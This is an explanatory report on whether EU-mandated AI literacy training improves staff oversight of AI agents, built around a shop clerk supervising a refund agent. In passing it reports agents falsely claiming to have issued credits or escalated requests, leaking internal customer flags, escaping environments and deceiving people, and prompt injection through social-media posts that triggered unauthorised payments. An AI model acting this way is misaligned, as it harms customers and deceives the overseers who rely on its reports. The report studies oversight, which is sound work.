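# Does mandated AI literacy training change how staff oversee AI agents?

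## The steps from a training duty to better oversight

AI literacy training is meant to help people use AI systems sensibly and recognise what can go wrong with them. Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires employers in the European Union to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, and many meet this duty with a short course. Companies are also handing work to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools and taking actions without a person directing each step. A member of staff is still responsible for what each agent does, and it is an open question whether the course makes that person better at overseeing the agent.

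For example, a clerk at an online shop who has passed a one-hour AI course with a quiz might supervise an AI agent that issues refunds. When a customer complains that the wrong kettle arrived, the agent looks up the order, checks whether the refund policy covers the complaint, sends the money if it does, and writes to the customer. Refunds above £200 need the clerk's approval. She can also read the log of finished cases and pause the agent.

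Shops can already buy most of this. On 30 November 2026, Amazon Web Services announced a customer-service agent that verifies the order, confirms that the wrong item went out, generates a return address and issues the refund. According to *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (Wheatley, 2026), a human steps in only when the refund exceeds a limit the company approved in advance or the case needs human judgement. The same release includes tools for finding agents that hand too many cases to humans, so there is commercial pressure to show clerks fewer cases.

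*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) illustrates what such an agent might get wrong with six tasks set at a support desk much like hers. In one, the user asks for a goodwill credit that none of the agent's tools can issue, and the wrong reply is to confirm the credit anyway. In another, the customer demands far more than policy allows, and the wrong reply is to promise the money or claim to have passed the request to Finance. There are also two customer accounts that look alike, and one ticket holds a planted comment in which the customer says that a staff member has promised a full refund.

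The clerk is the agent's supervisor because she is responsible for its work, whatever her job title. Oversight means setting limits on the agent, noticing its errors, and stopping or correcting it. She can't approve every step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says this becomes impossible as agents' chains of action grow longer, and recommends human decisions at defined points: approval checkpoints, live monitoring, batch review, and oversight with help from other AI. The clerk has an approval checkpoint at £200 and a log she can review in batches.

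The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. Someone could have all of that and still supervise a refund agent poorly. Her course is mandated training, meaning that staff take it because a law, regulator, insurer or employer requires it. It may also be accredited, meaning that a recognised body has approved it as meeting that body's standards, but accreditation alone is not evidence of the course's results.

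### Five premises and a silent one

The argument that mandated training improves oversight needs all of the following:

1. The duty leads employers to provide suitable training.
2. Staff pay attention to it and learn from it.
3. What they learn changes what they do at work, and the change lasts.
4. The behaviour that changes is the behaviour that oversight needs.
5. That behaviour catches errors that would otherwise do harm.

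Any one of these steps can fail in the clerk's shop even if the others succeed. They are easy to confuse because a course that works, in the ordinary sense, seems to achieve them all at once.

The employer might buy an hour of training on how chatbots work and how to write prompts. That suits the marketing team, but the clerk needed a course on refund agents, which she would have absorbed and acted on. Or the course might be excellent, but the clerk plays it in a muted tab while answering tickets, retakes the quiz until she passes, and gets the same certificate as everyone else.

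An employee may remember all of her training a month later and still approve requests without checking them carefully, because they arrive forty at a time, the agent is nearly always right, and her manager counts closed cases per hour. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) says that review quality can fall when approval requests come too often or under time pressure. Either could affect a reviewer who knows what to check. She might also check carefully for two weeks and then return to her old habits, which is why the premise requires the change to last.

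People most often skip the fourth premise. It could fail in the clerk's case because the examples in her course were all wrong sums, so she now compares every refund with the price the customer paid. In a test in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a refund agent wrote in its working notes that it should not reveal the shop's internal flags on a customer, then sent the customer a reply that exposed them. A clerk who watches amounts would miss that. She would also miss the false claim that a request is with Finance, because the sentence reads well and she could only find out that it is false by checking Finance's queue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the general point that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors, so people have to assess what the agent is doing while it is doing it. For retail agents, *When Agents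 Act Unwatched* (2026) places the decisive check before the refund or other irreversible change, and suggests comparing the proposed action with authoritative records of price, policy, identity and stock. A clerk who starts reading finished cases more carefully has changed her behaviour, but she is checking after the money has been paid out.

Finally, she could do exactly the right thing and make no difference. She might confirm the customer's identity before every approval, but the agent confuses the lookalike accounts only on £30 refunds, which never reach her. Or the payment system might already block mismatched accounts, so it would have stopped the errors she catches anyway. Or she might spot a bad run of refunds but pause the agent too late. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) treats the ability to monitor agents in real time and override them as the core of oversight, but warns that kill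 switches and rollbacks might not work on systems that act at superhuman speed and scale.

The losses at each step multiply. If each of the five steps preserved 80% of the benefit, about a third would remain at the end (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The 80% is an invented figure, and a generous one for some of the steps. A course can therefore appear to work well at every step examined and still improve oversight only modestly.

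The argument also depends on an unstated sixth premise, that the training does no harm. Losing an hour of the clerk's time is a small harm. It would be more harmful if the clerk checked less because the certificate made her confident, or if a manager raised the £200 limit because the staff are "trained now". In either case, the first five premises could hold to some degree and the shop could still end up with worse oversight than before.

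### What evaluations of training measure

Trainers have their own scheme, which covers some of the same steps. Donald Kirkpatrick, an American professor, set out four levels of training evaluation in 1959. Kirkpatrick Partners, the firm that carries on his work, defines them in *The New World Kirkpatrick Model* (2024). The first level, reaction, is how favourable, engaging and relevant participants find the training. The second, learning, is how far they acquire the intended knowledge, skills, attitude, confidence and commitment. The third, behaviour, is how far they apply what they learned once back on the job. The fourth, results, is how far the outcomes the organisation wanted come about.

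For the clerk, the feedback form measures reaction and the quiz measures learning. Behaviour is whether she opens the order record before approving, say three months later. Results are fewer wrongful refunds and fewer leaked notes. Learning corresponds to the second premise and results to the fifth. Behaviour covers the third, and covers the fourth only if the evaluator picked the right behaviour to measure. Reaction corresponds to none of the premises, because the argument doesn't depend on whether the clerk enjoyed the course. The scheme doesn't cover the first premise, because it starts once a course exists.

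Training evaluations tend to use the measures that are easiest to collect. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria* (Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 1998) cites American industry data from the mid-1990s, when companies collected trainees' reactions for over 90% of courses, tested learning in about a third, looked at behaviour in about a tenth, and looked at results in almost none. The pattern has persisted in at least some fields. *Monitoring and evaluation in disaster management courses* found 50 courses that used learning measures to assess objectives about remembering material, and six studies that assessed such objectives by looking at behaviour.

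This would matter little if the measures that are easy to collect predicted the harder ones. Alliger's team tested this by pooling 111 correlations from 34 studies. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the two measures have no straight-line relationship.) How much people liked a course correlated at only 0.02 with how much they learned. How much they learned correlated at 0.11 with their later performance on the job, and squaring that figure shows that the two share about 1% of their variation. Trainees' own opinion of whether the course was useful predicted job performance slightly better than their test scores did, at 0.18, though that figure comes from only three studies. Alliger and colleagues suggest that people who judge usefulness take into account the workplace they are about to return to.

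Research on transfer examines whether people apply what they learned in a course to their work. QIC-WD's *Training Transfer* (2022), a research summary, separates maintenance (whether the learning persists) from generalisation (whether people can apply it in settings unlike the classroom). It also distinguishes near transfer, where job tasks are very similar to the training, from far transfer, where they differ. Going from an awareness course to a shift supervising a shop's refund agent looks like far transfer, while an hour of practice on that shop's own refund log would make it near transfer.

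Researchers also try to separate what people can do from what they actually do. *Technology-enhanced training for prehospital mass-casualty incident preparedness* added a "Level 2+" between learning and behaviour, for performance in a realistic simulation that assessors scored against an outside standard. Alliger's team classed role plays and simulations as learning, and found that they correlated with job performance at 0.18, which is weak but stronger than the correlation for knowledge tests. If the clerk catches an error in a test exercise, that shows she can catch one, but not that she will when forty approvals are waiting.

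None of this shows that training fails. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of training in organizations*, pooled studies of workplace training and found an average effect on behaviour of 0.62 standard deviations, a standard deviation being a measure of how widely people's scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, that puts the average trained worker level with the 73rd percentile of the comparison group. This is a medium to large effect, and it doesn't contradict the 0.11. The correlation compares people who took the same course with one another. If a course improved every clerk's checking by the same amount, quiz scores would predict nothing about who checks well, and the course would still have worked. So a quiz result is poor evidence in both directions, and someone has to go and measure the behaviour. (The 0.62 is also an average over organisational training in general.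 It is no estimate for an hour of video that staff watch because a law requires it.)

### How to read a trial

The simplest way to measure the effect of training is to compare staff before and after it. *The Primary Care and Environmental Health e-Learning Course*, a feasibility study of an online course for general practitioners, used that design, with no random assignment. But other things change over the same period. If the shop updates its refund agent in the same month as the course, the clerks may catch fewer errors because the agent makes fewer.

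A randomised trial deals with this by letting chance decide who gets the training. Suppose a computer picks 100 of 200 clerks at random to take the course now, and the other 100 take it in six months. Those who wait are the control group, and their results show what would have happened without the course, including any effect of the agent update. Each clerk then works through the same queue of refunds, in which the researchers have planted one mistake, called a seeded error, to see whether the clerk catches it.

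Suppose 40 of the trained clerks catch it and 30 of the controls do. The difference is 10 percentage points. It is also accurate to say that the trained clerks caught a third more, but this makes the same difference sound larger. With groups of this size, the difference might be due to chance. The usual 95% confidence interval, a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 3 points worse to 23 points better.

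Many studies report an odds ratio instead. The odds of a catch are the catches divided by the misses, which gives 40/60, or 0.67, for the trained clerks and 30/70, or 0.43, for the controls. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.56, where 1 would mean no difference. The trained clerks made 33% more catches, so it would be wrong to read the odds ratio as "56% more catches". The gap widens when the outcome is common. If 90 trained clerks and 80 controls had caught the error, the odds would be 9 and 4 and the odds ratio 2.25, but the trained clerks would have made only 12.5% more catches.

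Randomisation makes the comparison between groups fair, but even a flawless trial that ends with a quiz tests only whether staff learn. It doesn't test the later steps from learning to better oversight.

### Borrowing evidence from other fields

The training duty and AI agents are both too new for there to be a body of trials measuring whether mandated AI courses prevent wrongful refunds. Employers have required other kinds of courses for much longer, and each of these older fields resembles the clerk's situation in some respect. Security-awareness training teaches office workers to spot the rare bad item among many harmless ones. Accredited medical courses are meant to change the habits of busy professionals. Anti-harassment training shows what employers do with a course when they also have a legal reason to hold it.

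The resemblance can mislead because the tasks, motives and feedback differ. A fraudulent email is a single object that somebody can inspect, whereas the agent's mistake may be at step nine of a log in which every other step is fine. A doctor has a licence to protect and a patient in the room, while the clerk has a target for closed cases. Feedback may be the largest difference, because people rarely improve when they never learn of their mistakes. An employee who clicks on a simulated phishing email can learn of the mistake within seconds, but a clerk who approves a refund to the wrong account may never hear about it.

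Evidence from other fields is still useful despite these differences. If a course fails in a field where the task is easier and feedback is faster than in the clerk's job, that is a bad sign for her course, while success there is only weak evidence that hers will work.

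## What the EU AI Act requires of employers

From 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act required employers to do what they could to bring their staff to "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Since 27 July 2026, it has instead required them to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows both wordings.

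The duty applies to providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and to deployers, which use them in their work. A shop that buys an AI agent to handle refunds is a deployer. Under both the old and new wording, it has to consider what its staff already know, the setting where the system will run, and the people it will be used on. The new wording adds that employers don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of AI literacy.

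*EU AI Act Article 4* (Clemens, 2026), a guide for freelancers, repeats the common summary that the change turned a duty to achieve a result into a duty to make an effort. This overstates the old duty, which bound employers only "to their best extent". Still, the old duty set a target for what staff should know, and that target was the only part of Article 4 that depended on whether the training worked. An authority could ask whether an employee knew enough for her job, and if she plainly didn't, the employer would have had to explain why it couldn't do better. Now the authority can ask what the employer did and whether that suited its staff and systems.

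### How the duty became softer

The European Commission's first proposal, in November 2025, went further. Under it, the Commission and the Member States would foster AI literacy "instead of enforcing unspecified obligations on operators". Employers would have kept a training duty only for high-risk systems, a legal category for uses that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had to agree to any change, and their deal kept a general duty on employers. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026) describes the provisional agreement of May 2026 as softening the duty in order to accommodate smaller firms. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June. The final text also includes a version of the Commission's idea.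 The Commission and the Member States must now help employers comply, and the Commission must publish practical examples.

The preamble to the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains why the duty was softened. Stakeholders had reported that a strict duty to reach a sufficient level of AI literacy wouldn't suit every kind of organisation, and data indicated that it added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller firms. The preamble also says that AI literacy should be a strategic priority whether or not the law requires it. However, the duty adds little for employers who would train their staff anyway, so softening it mainly reduces the pressure on those who wouldn't. The preamble cites no evidence on whether training makes anyone better at using or supervising AI.

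### Who is covered, and whether agents count

The AI literacy duty covers almost every organisation that uses AI at work. *AI literacy*, guidance from the Bundesnetzagentur, which enforces the duty in Germany, applies it to organisations of every size and sector, and to ordinary chatbots as well as specialised systems. The duty also extends to contractors who operate AI on an organisation's behalf, so a shop can't avoid it by outsourcing its support desk. Clemens points out that a freelancer who drafts client proposals with a chatbot is also a deployer.

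The clerk's approval limit is in pounds, so her shop may well be in Britain, but the Act could still apply to it. The Act covers deployers outside the EU if their AI system's output is used in the EU. A refund decision sent to a customer in Dublin would probably count.

The Act has no separate category for AI agents, but the European Commission considers the existing definitions broad enough to cover them. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, including decisions, that can influence its surroundings. A refund agent fits that description. However, the Commission says only that agents will "typically" be AI systems, and it calls its views preliminary. According to MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, the Commission's views prompted questions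 about whether agents always qualify.

Agents had become a more pressing subject by the autumn. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, argued for international cooperation on AI safety by citing agents that had escaped their environment, inserted malicious code and deceived people that summer. Her reported remarks didn't mention the staff who supervise agents.

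The Commission's advice on AI literacy is still based on an older way of using AI at work. In its example, a company's employees use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate text, and the Commission says they should know about specific risks such as hallucination, where a model generates false information. That advice suits someone who reads each output before using it, but a clerk who works with an AI agent never sees most of what the agent does.

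### What an employer has to do

The 2025 version of the European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers, set out the minimum content for AI literacy measures. An employer should give staff a general understanding of AI and of how the organisation uses it. It should also consider whether it is a provider or a deployer and what staff need to know about the risks of the particular systems in use, then base its measures on that analysis. Clemens quotes the version updated on 27 July 2026, and the amendment seems to have left this practical advice largely unchanged.

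The European Commission warned that asking staff to read an AI system's instructions might not give them enough AI literacy. It also said that a "human in the loop", meaning a person who checks or approves what an AI system does, needs skills specific to that system. Data Protection Report's *AI literacy the Commission's pointers on building your programme* (2025), a legal commentary, concludes that having a human in the loop doesn't exempt a company from the literacy requirement. Literacy matters more for those people, because they can't properly oversee a system they don't understand.

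But employers don't have to check whether anyone has acquired those skills. Even under the stricter wording, the European Commission said that Article 4 created no obligation to measure what employees know. Employers don't need a certificate either, and an internal record of training or other guidance is enough. The Bundesnetzagentur says there is no standard course because needs vary with the systems an organisation uses, the risks, the tasks staff perform and what they already know. That is a sensible reason not to prescribe one course for everybody, but a weaker reason not to check the results, since an employer could choose its own course and still test whether its clerks can spot a bad refund.

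The German guidance recommends that employers regularly evaluate their measures, for example by asking whether they met their objectives, and run refresher training when systems change. It also suggests training staff in stages, starting with the basics of AI, then covering the technology and risks of the systems in use, and then particular roles. The clerk's one-hour course would probably cover only the basics. These recommendations are advisory, and the regulator describes its list of possible content as non-binding.

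### Penalties and records

National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check whether products comply with EU rules, have been able to enforce Article 4 since 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office supervises some AI companies directly, but national authorities supervise ordinary deployers such as the shop.

The Act sets EU-wide maximum fines for particular breaches. Using a prohibited AI practice can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €15 million or 3% for a list of other breaches, including deployers' failures with high-risk systems. Neither maximum covers Article 4 in the text from Osborne Clarke. Member States must still set penalties for any infringement of the Act, which may include fines, warnings and non-monetary measures, so the penalty for breaching Article 4 depends on national law.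 The Commission has said that a penalty is more likely if there is proof that a lack of training led to an incident.

No authority seems to have penalised an employer under Article 4 so far in any widely reported case. After only four months, that is weak evidence of what authorities will do later. But Uuk also reports criticism of the Commission over the pace and resourcing of the Act's enforcement in general. An employer deciding in December 2026 how much to spend on training has little reason to expect a large fine for spending too little.

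An employer may worry more about a lawsuit. The Commission says that a person who suffers harm may be able to sue under national law, although the Act creates no right to compensation. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if it results in harm. The agency therefore recommends keeping records of what the training covered, how long it lasted and who took part, so that the organisation can prove at any time that it complied.

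This is good advice for the employer, but it rewards attendance rather than learning. A list of attendees gives the shop some protection even if the clerk learned nothing, much as anti-harassment courses can help American employers defend themselves in court. The list doesn't even show what staff thought of the training, which is the lowest level of evaluation in Kirkpatrick's scheme.

Showing that its clerks caught nine out of ten errors planted as a test would be stronger evidence of a shop's care than a list of names. But a cautious lawyer might prefer the list, because if the clerks caught only two out of ten and the shop carried on as before, the result would be evidence that it had known about the problem.

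### The stricter rules for high-risk systems

The Act requires much more when an AI system is high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must also supply it in a way that enables them to understand its capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be enabled to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking.

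Article 14 comes closer to the clerk's real difficulty than anything in Article 4 because it names automation bias. But it asks for awareness of the bias, and a supervisor can describe the bias accurately in a quiz and still approve the fortieth request of the morning without checking it properly.

Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If the clerk were overseeing such a system, even an excellent course wouldn't be enough without the authority to pause it, and a target for cases closed per hour might be hard to reconcile with the necessary support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

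The Act requires a second person's check for only one use, when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent and trained people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Exceptions are possible for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

The summer's amendment left these duties in place for most high-risk systems but postponed them. For systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, the softened Article 4 is the only provision of the Act in force that obliges deployers to address their staff's understanding of AI.

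### Would the clerk's course comply?

Article 26 almost certainly wouldn't apply to her shop, even after December 2027, because retail refunds aren't in any of the eight areas where the Act lists high-risk uses. Those areas are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

The list does include some similar systems, such as AI that public authorities use to decide whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A benefits officer who approves an agent's larger payments, reads its log and can pause it does nearly the same work as the clerk. But her employer will have to make sure that she has competence, training, authority and support, and the clerk's employer won't. The list also includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance.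 If the clerk's manager used such a tool to score her, the shop could have stricter oversight duties for that tool than for the agent that pays customers.

The Act ranks systems by the harm they could do, and losing a benefit is usually worse than losing the price of a kettle. But the difficulty of supervising an agent depends on factors such as how fast it acts, how rarely it fails and how hard its failures are to notice. The legal category isn't based on any of these, so the clerk could have the harder job despite having a weaker entitlement to training.

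The one-hour general course might fall short of Article 4 because it is too general. The Act sets no minimum number of hours, but employers have to take into account the context in which staff will use the system. A course on how chatbots work that is identical for the marketing team and the support desk doesn't address refunds. Under the old wording, it would have been easy to argue that this left the clerk short of a sufficient level of AI literacy. The shop can now reply that an hour on chatbots does support the development of her literacy, if only a little, which is the standard in the new wording.

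On balance, the general hour looks doubtful on its own but easy to repair. The shop could add half an hour on the refund agent and its known errors, write a page explaining why these staff received this training, and keep a list of who attended. An authority would probably accept that, though the text leaves room for a stricter view. (For a one-person business, Clemens thinks that a one-page note on AI use and a short training record are enough.)

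Suppose the clerk attends both sessions and the following week approves a reply in which the agent falsely claims to have passed a request to Finance. The shop has still complied with Article 4, and it would probably have complied even if no clerk on the desk could find that error, because the article doesn't require anyone to check whether they can.

### What employers provide

The legal minimum matters less if most employers exceed it, but there is little evidence on whether they do. The Commission keeps a public repository of AI literacy practices, with more than 40 initiatives from companies and the public sector, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal. Organisations submitted these themselves in response to two surveys. The Commission checks entries for transparency and reliability but doesn't endorse or evaluate them, and an employer that copies one gets no presumption of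 compliance.

Readers can learn from the repository what a good programme might look like, but not what training a typical clerk gets. Organisations that volunteer a description of their training are probably prouder of it than most, and they are a tiny fraction of those covered. Velasco and colleagues cite figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, that put the share of EU enterprises with ten or more employees using AI at 20% in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The share was 55% among large enterprises. By country, it ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark.

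Employer surveys have a different weakness. In a 2025 World Economic Forum survey, which Velasco and colleagues also cite, 77% of firms said they planned to retrain staff or improve their skills to work alongside AI. The firms were reporting only plans, and the training could be anything from an hour of video to a month of supervised practice.

Velasco and colleagues argue that corporate training mostly aims at productivity, teaching people to get good output from AI tools, whereas the law concerns whether they understand how the tools fail and cause harm. They give no count of courses to support this, but it is plausible, since employers see the benefit of faster work every day but almost never see the benefit of a prevented error. Such training would teach the clerk almost nothing she needs, because she doesn't write prompts. The agent takes its instructions from the shop's settings and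 the customers' messages.

The Commission's account of its own staff training shows what a large, willing employer can offer. The Commission provides separate learning packages for generalists, managers and developers, resources for each AI tool available to staff, regular question-and-answer sessions, and a community where staff can ask experts questions. This is much closer to suitable training than a single general course, but the account doesn't cover what staff do differently as a result.

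### Tiers, tests and certificates

Velasco and colleagues, writing for the think tank Interface, propose that employers match training to how each person works with AI. Everyone would get baseline training (L0) on what AI is, which systems the organisation uses, and general risks such as fabricated output. People whose jobs require them to use AI would reach L1, which covers the limits and failures of their particular systems, how to verify output, and when to pass a problem on. People who operate or oversee high-risk systems would reach L2, which covers how to monitor a system, how to recognise when it malfunctions or drifts from its normal behaviour, and when and how to override it.

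Higher tiers require more proof. For L0, a record of awareness training is enough. L1 adds a written explanation of why the training suits the role and its risks. Only L2 requires a documented assessment of the person's competence, which the employer would repeat at least once a year or when the system changes.

This scheme would be a clear improvement on one course for everybody, but it puts the clerk at the wrong level. Her agent isn't high-risk, so she belongs in L1 with people who use a chatbot to draft letters. Yet she spends her day monitoring the agent, looking for malfunctions and deciding whether to intervene, which are L2 skills. The scheme is meant to match training to how people actually work with AI, but it reserves oversight training for those who work with high-risk systems. An employer could fix this by giving L2 training to anyone who supervises an agent, whatever the agent's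 legal status.

The brief has two versions, both dated 25 August 2026. In the PDF, Velasco and colleagues write that there is "no published evidence" that any AI literacy programme run by a company or public body meets the demands of Article 4. The revised web version, Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), reflects the amendment and omits that statement. It doesn't name any programme that has since been shown to work, and Interface still calls for validated ways to find out whether training improves understanding and supports responsible behaviour.

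The PDF treats the original Article 4 as the law in force, so its statement concerns the old standard of a sufficient level of AI literacy. Almost any relevant course satisfies the new wording, which requires little more than a suitable effort. The PDF is still right that nobody has published a demonstration that an AI literacy programme gives staff enough understanding for their work. This doesn't show that the programmes fail, since some may work well without anyone having checked.

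Checking would be difficult with the existing tests. Both versions of the brief cite Lintner's 2024 systematic review of AI literacy scales. Lintner found that researchers had built the validated scales for students and the general population, and had tested few of them beyond basic validity (roughly, whether a scale measures what it is meant to measure). They had tested none across cultures, which is a practical problem for a law that applies in 27 countries. A better general scale could show that the clerk understands AI, but the shop needs to know whether she can find the bad refund in a log.

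Velasco and colleagues advise against certification for now. Without a validated way to measure learning, they argue, a certificate would formalise box-ticking and make untested courses look rigorous. But buyers still need some way to tell a serious course from a worthless one, and a small shop can't run its own evaluation. The brief proposes a shared benchmark for what courses should contain, with certificates to follow once good tests exist. A benchmark would screen out courses that don't cover failures at all, but it wouldn't show which of the remaining courses work.

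The United Kingdom's free AI Skills Hub offers short courses that companies developed and that are assessed against a benchmark from Skills England, a government body. Anyone who completes one earns a government-backed digital badge to show to employers. The wider programme, with partners including Google, Microsoft and IBM, aims to train 10 million workers by 2030. The badge shows that the holder finished a course with approved content, which is more than an unknown certificate shows, but it isn't evidence of how the holder will supervise AI agents. British employers don't have to take part, and only the EU places a general literacy duty on organisations that use AI. A US executive order promotes AI literacy through schools, teacher training and apprenticeships, and China has concentrated on compulsory lessons in schools. The closest American counterpart to the EU duty is a framework from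 NIST, the US standards agency. It doesn't use the term "AI literacy", but it calls for personnel to receive risk training relevant to their duties, which for the clerk would mean a course about refunds.

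## What staff do when they oversee an agent

A course about refunds can improve the clerk's oversight only if it changes what she does, and "checking the AI's work" is too vague a description of that. If she asks a chatbot about the returns policy, checking means reading one answer and deciding whether to use it, and nothing happens to a customer until she acts. With an agent, she has at least six jobs: limiting what it can access or change, approving or refusing its actions, watching it run, steering or stopping it, auditing its log afterwards, and escalating problems to someone with more authority or expertise. A course might help with some of these jobs but not others, depending on whether she lacks knowledge, skill, time or authority.

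*Agentic Literacy Debt* (Nama, 2026), a conceptual paper with no experiment, argues that AI literacy teaching prepares people to use chatbots but not agents. The teaching assumes that people can see and judge an output, can reconsider before any harm follows, and are the ones who act. All three assumptions can fail at once when an agent has access to money. In attacks that security researchers documented in 2025, instructions planted in public social-media posts caused agents to make unauthorised cryptocurrency payments without their owners seeing any output to judge.

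Nama expects the gap to grow over time and so calls it a debt. People get used to granting permissions without checking them, agents start to interact with other agents, and organisations that skip the teaching don't build the capacity to provide it later. Nama proposes that people learn to delegate to agents, oversee them, work out who is responsible for harm, recognise that outsiders can manipulate an agent through the data it reads, know when they are dealing with an agent, and trust it neither too much nor too little.

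This would make a better syllabus than an hour on chatbots, but the paper gives no evidence that people who learned all of it would supervise differently. The point about reversibility also needs qualifying. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled agent actions looked irreversible. But the study's example of an irreversible action is emailing a customer, which the refund agent does routinely.

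### Setting limits

The clerk's shop has already set one limit, at £200. It could also restrict which customer records the agent can open, or how many refunds it can issue in an hour. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes detailed limits of this kind on a platform for running scientific computing jobs. On the strictest setting, the agent only proposes changes, and on the loosest it acts without confirmation. By default, it can edit files inside the user's project folders but has to ask before changing anything elsewhere or submitting a job. Without that rule, an agent could change its own permissions by editing its configuration.

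Staff who set limits on an agent have to anticipate failures before there is any output to check, so they are usually constrained by how well they know the ways that particular agent goes wrong. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used software agents at work for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. One developer kept adding to a list of things the agent must never delete. Another used the default settings. A third couldn't choose the settings because a different team had set up the agent.

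The clerk is probably in the third developer's position. A course could teach her that the agent confuses lookalike accounts, but if only the IT department can change the agent's permissions, she can do no more than request a change.

When people can choose how much independence to give an agent, their limits seem to depend more on who they are than on the type of work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about how much independence they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, from documentation to security. Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in their answers, and differences between kinds of work for only 2%. The rest includes each developer's own way of varying independence from task to task. Training could therefore lead the most permissive supervisors to set limits closer to their colleagues', though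 a company policy might do so faster.

### Approving and refusing

An approval request pauses the agent and shows the supervisor the proposed action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that some products also let supervisors edit the action before approving it or attach comments, and that some agents request approval only when they need to leave a closed-off workspace. A request may look reasonable to the clerk and still be wrong. Whether "Refund £240 to this account" is right depends on whose account it is and what the customer bought.

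Most of the data on approvals comes from programmers, who were among the first to use agents heavily. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of permission requests. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because a careful supervisor would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were fine. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans it shows them, so they do object to some things, although a plan may simply contain more to disagree with.

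Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The vendor told them they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people and doesn't track anyone's attention over time. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real supervisor. But the clerk's bad refunds won't be as obvious as the command was.

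Self-reports are only a little more reassuring. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed believed they read permission requests carefully. One participant said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

Wu and colleagues found that 64% of the developers they studied often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So people who check an agent's output well don't necessarily check its actions well, which is a problem for any course that teaches staff to check outputs and relies on the habit carrying over to actions.

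The survey gives more reason to doubt that awareness courses make staff more careful. Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who approve everything may run into more incidents, so the association doesn't show that awareness causes carelessness. But if knowing about the risks made people much more careful, we would expect the opposite pattern. Developers on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also reported more approvals without close review than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

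### Two hundred requests a day

Knowledge may matter less for approvals because staff run out of time before they can use it. Suppose the shop grows and the clerk receives 200 approval requests a day. At ten seconds each, they take her about 33 minutes. At two minutes each, roughly enough to open the order and compare it with the policy, they take nearly seven hours and leave her little time for customers.

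Suppose also that one request in 1,000 is harmful. She would then see one about every five working days, or 46 in a year of 230 working days. If she caught them at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, she would stop about six, but that rate comes from a different task, so this is only an illustration. She might not learn about the other 40, so she would probably consider the year a success.

She could compromise by spending two minutes on each of the 20 riskiest requests and ten seconds on each of the rest, which would take 70 minutes. That works only if the harmful request is usually among the 20. A course on this agent's known errors could plausibly teach her to choose them well.

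Each request may also come to involve more work. In February 2026, Anthropic cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, which is a measure of difficulty rather than of how long the agent runs. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5, which it describes as built for long-running work. A supervisor who delegates such a task has to work out whether the agent succeeded, and may have to check work that would have taken a person several hours.

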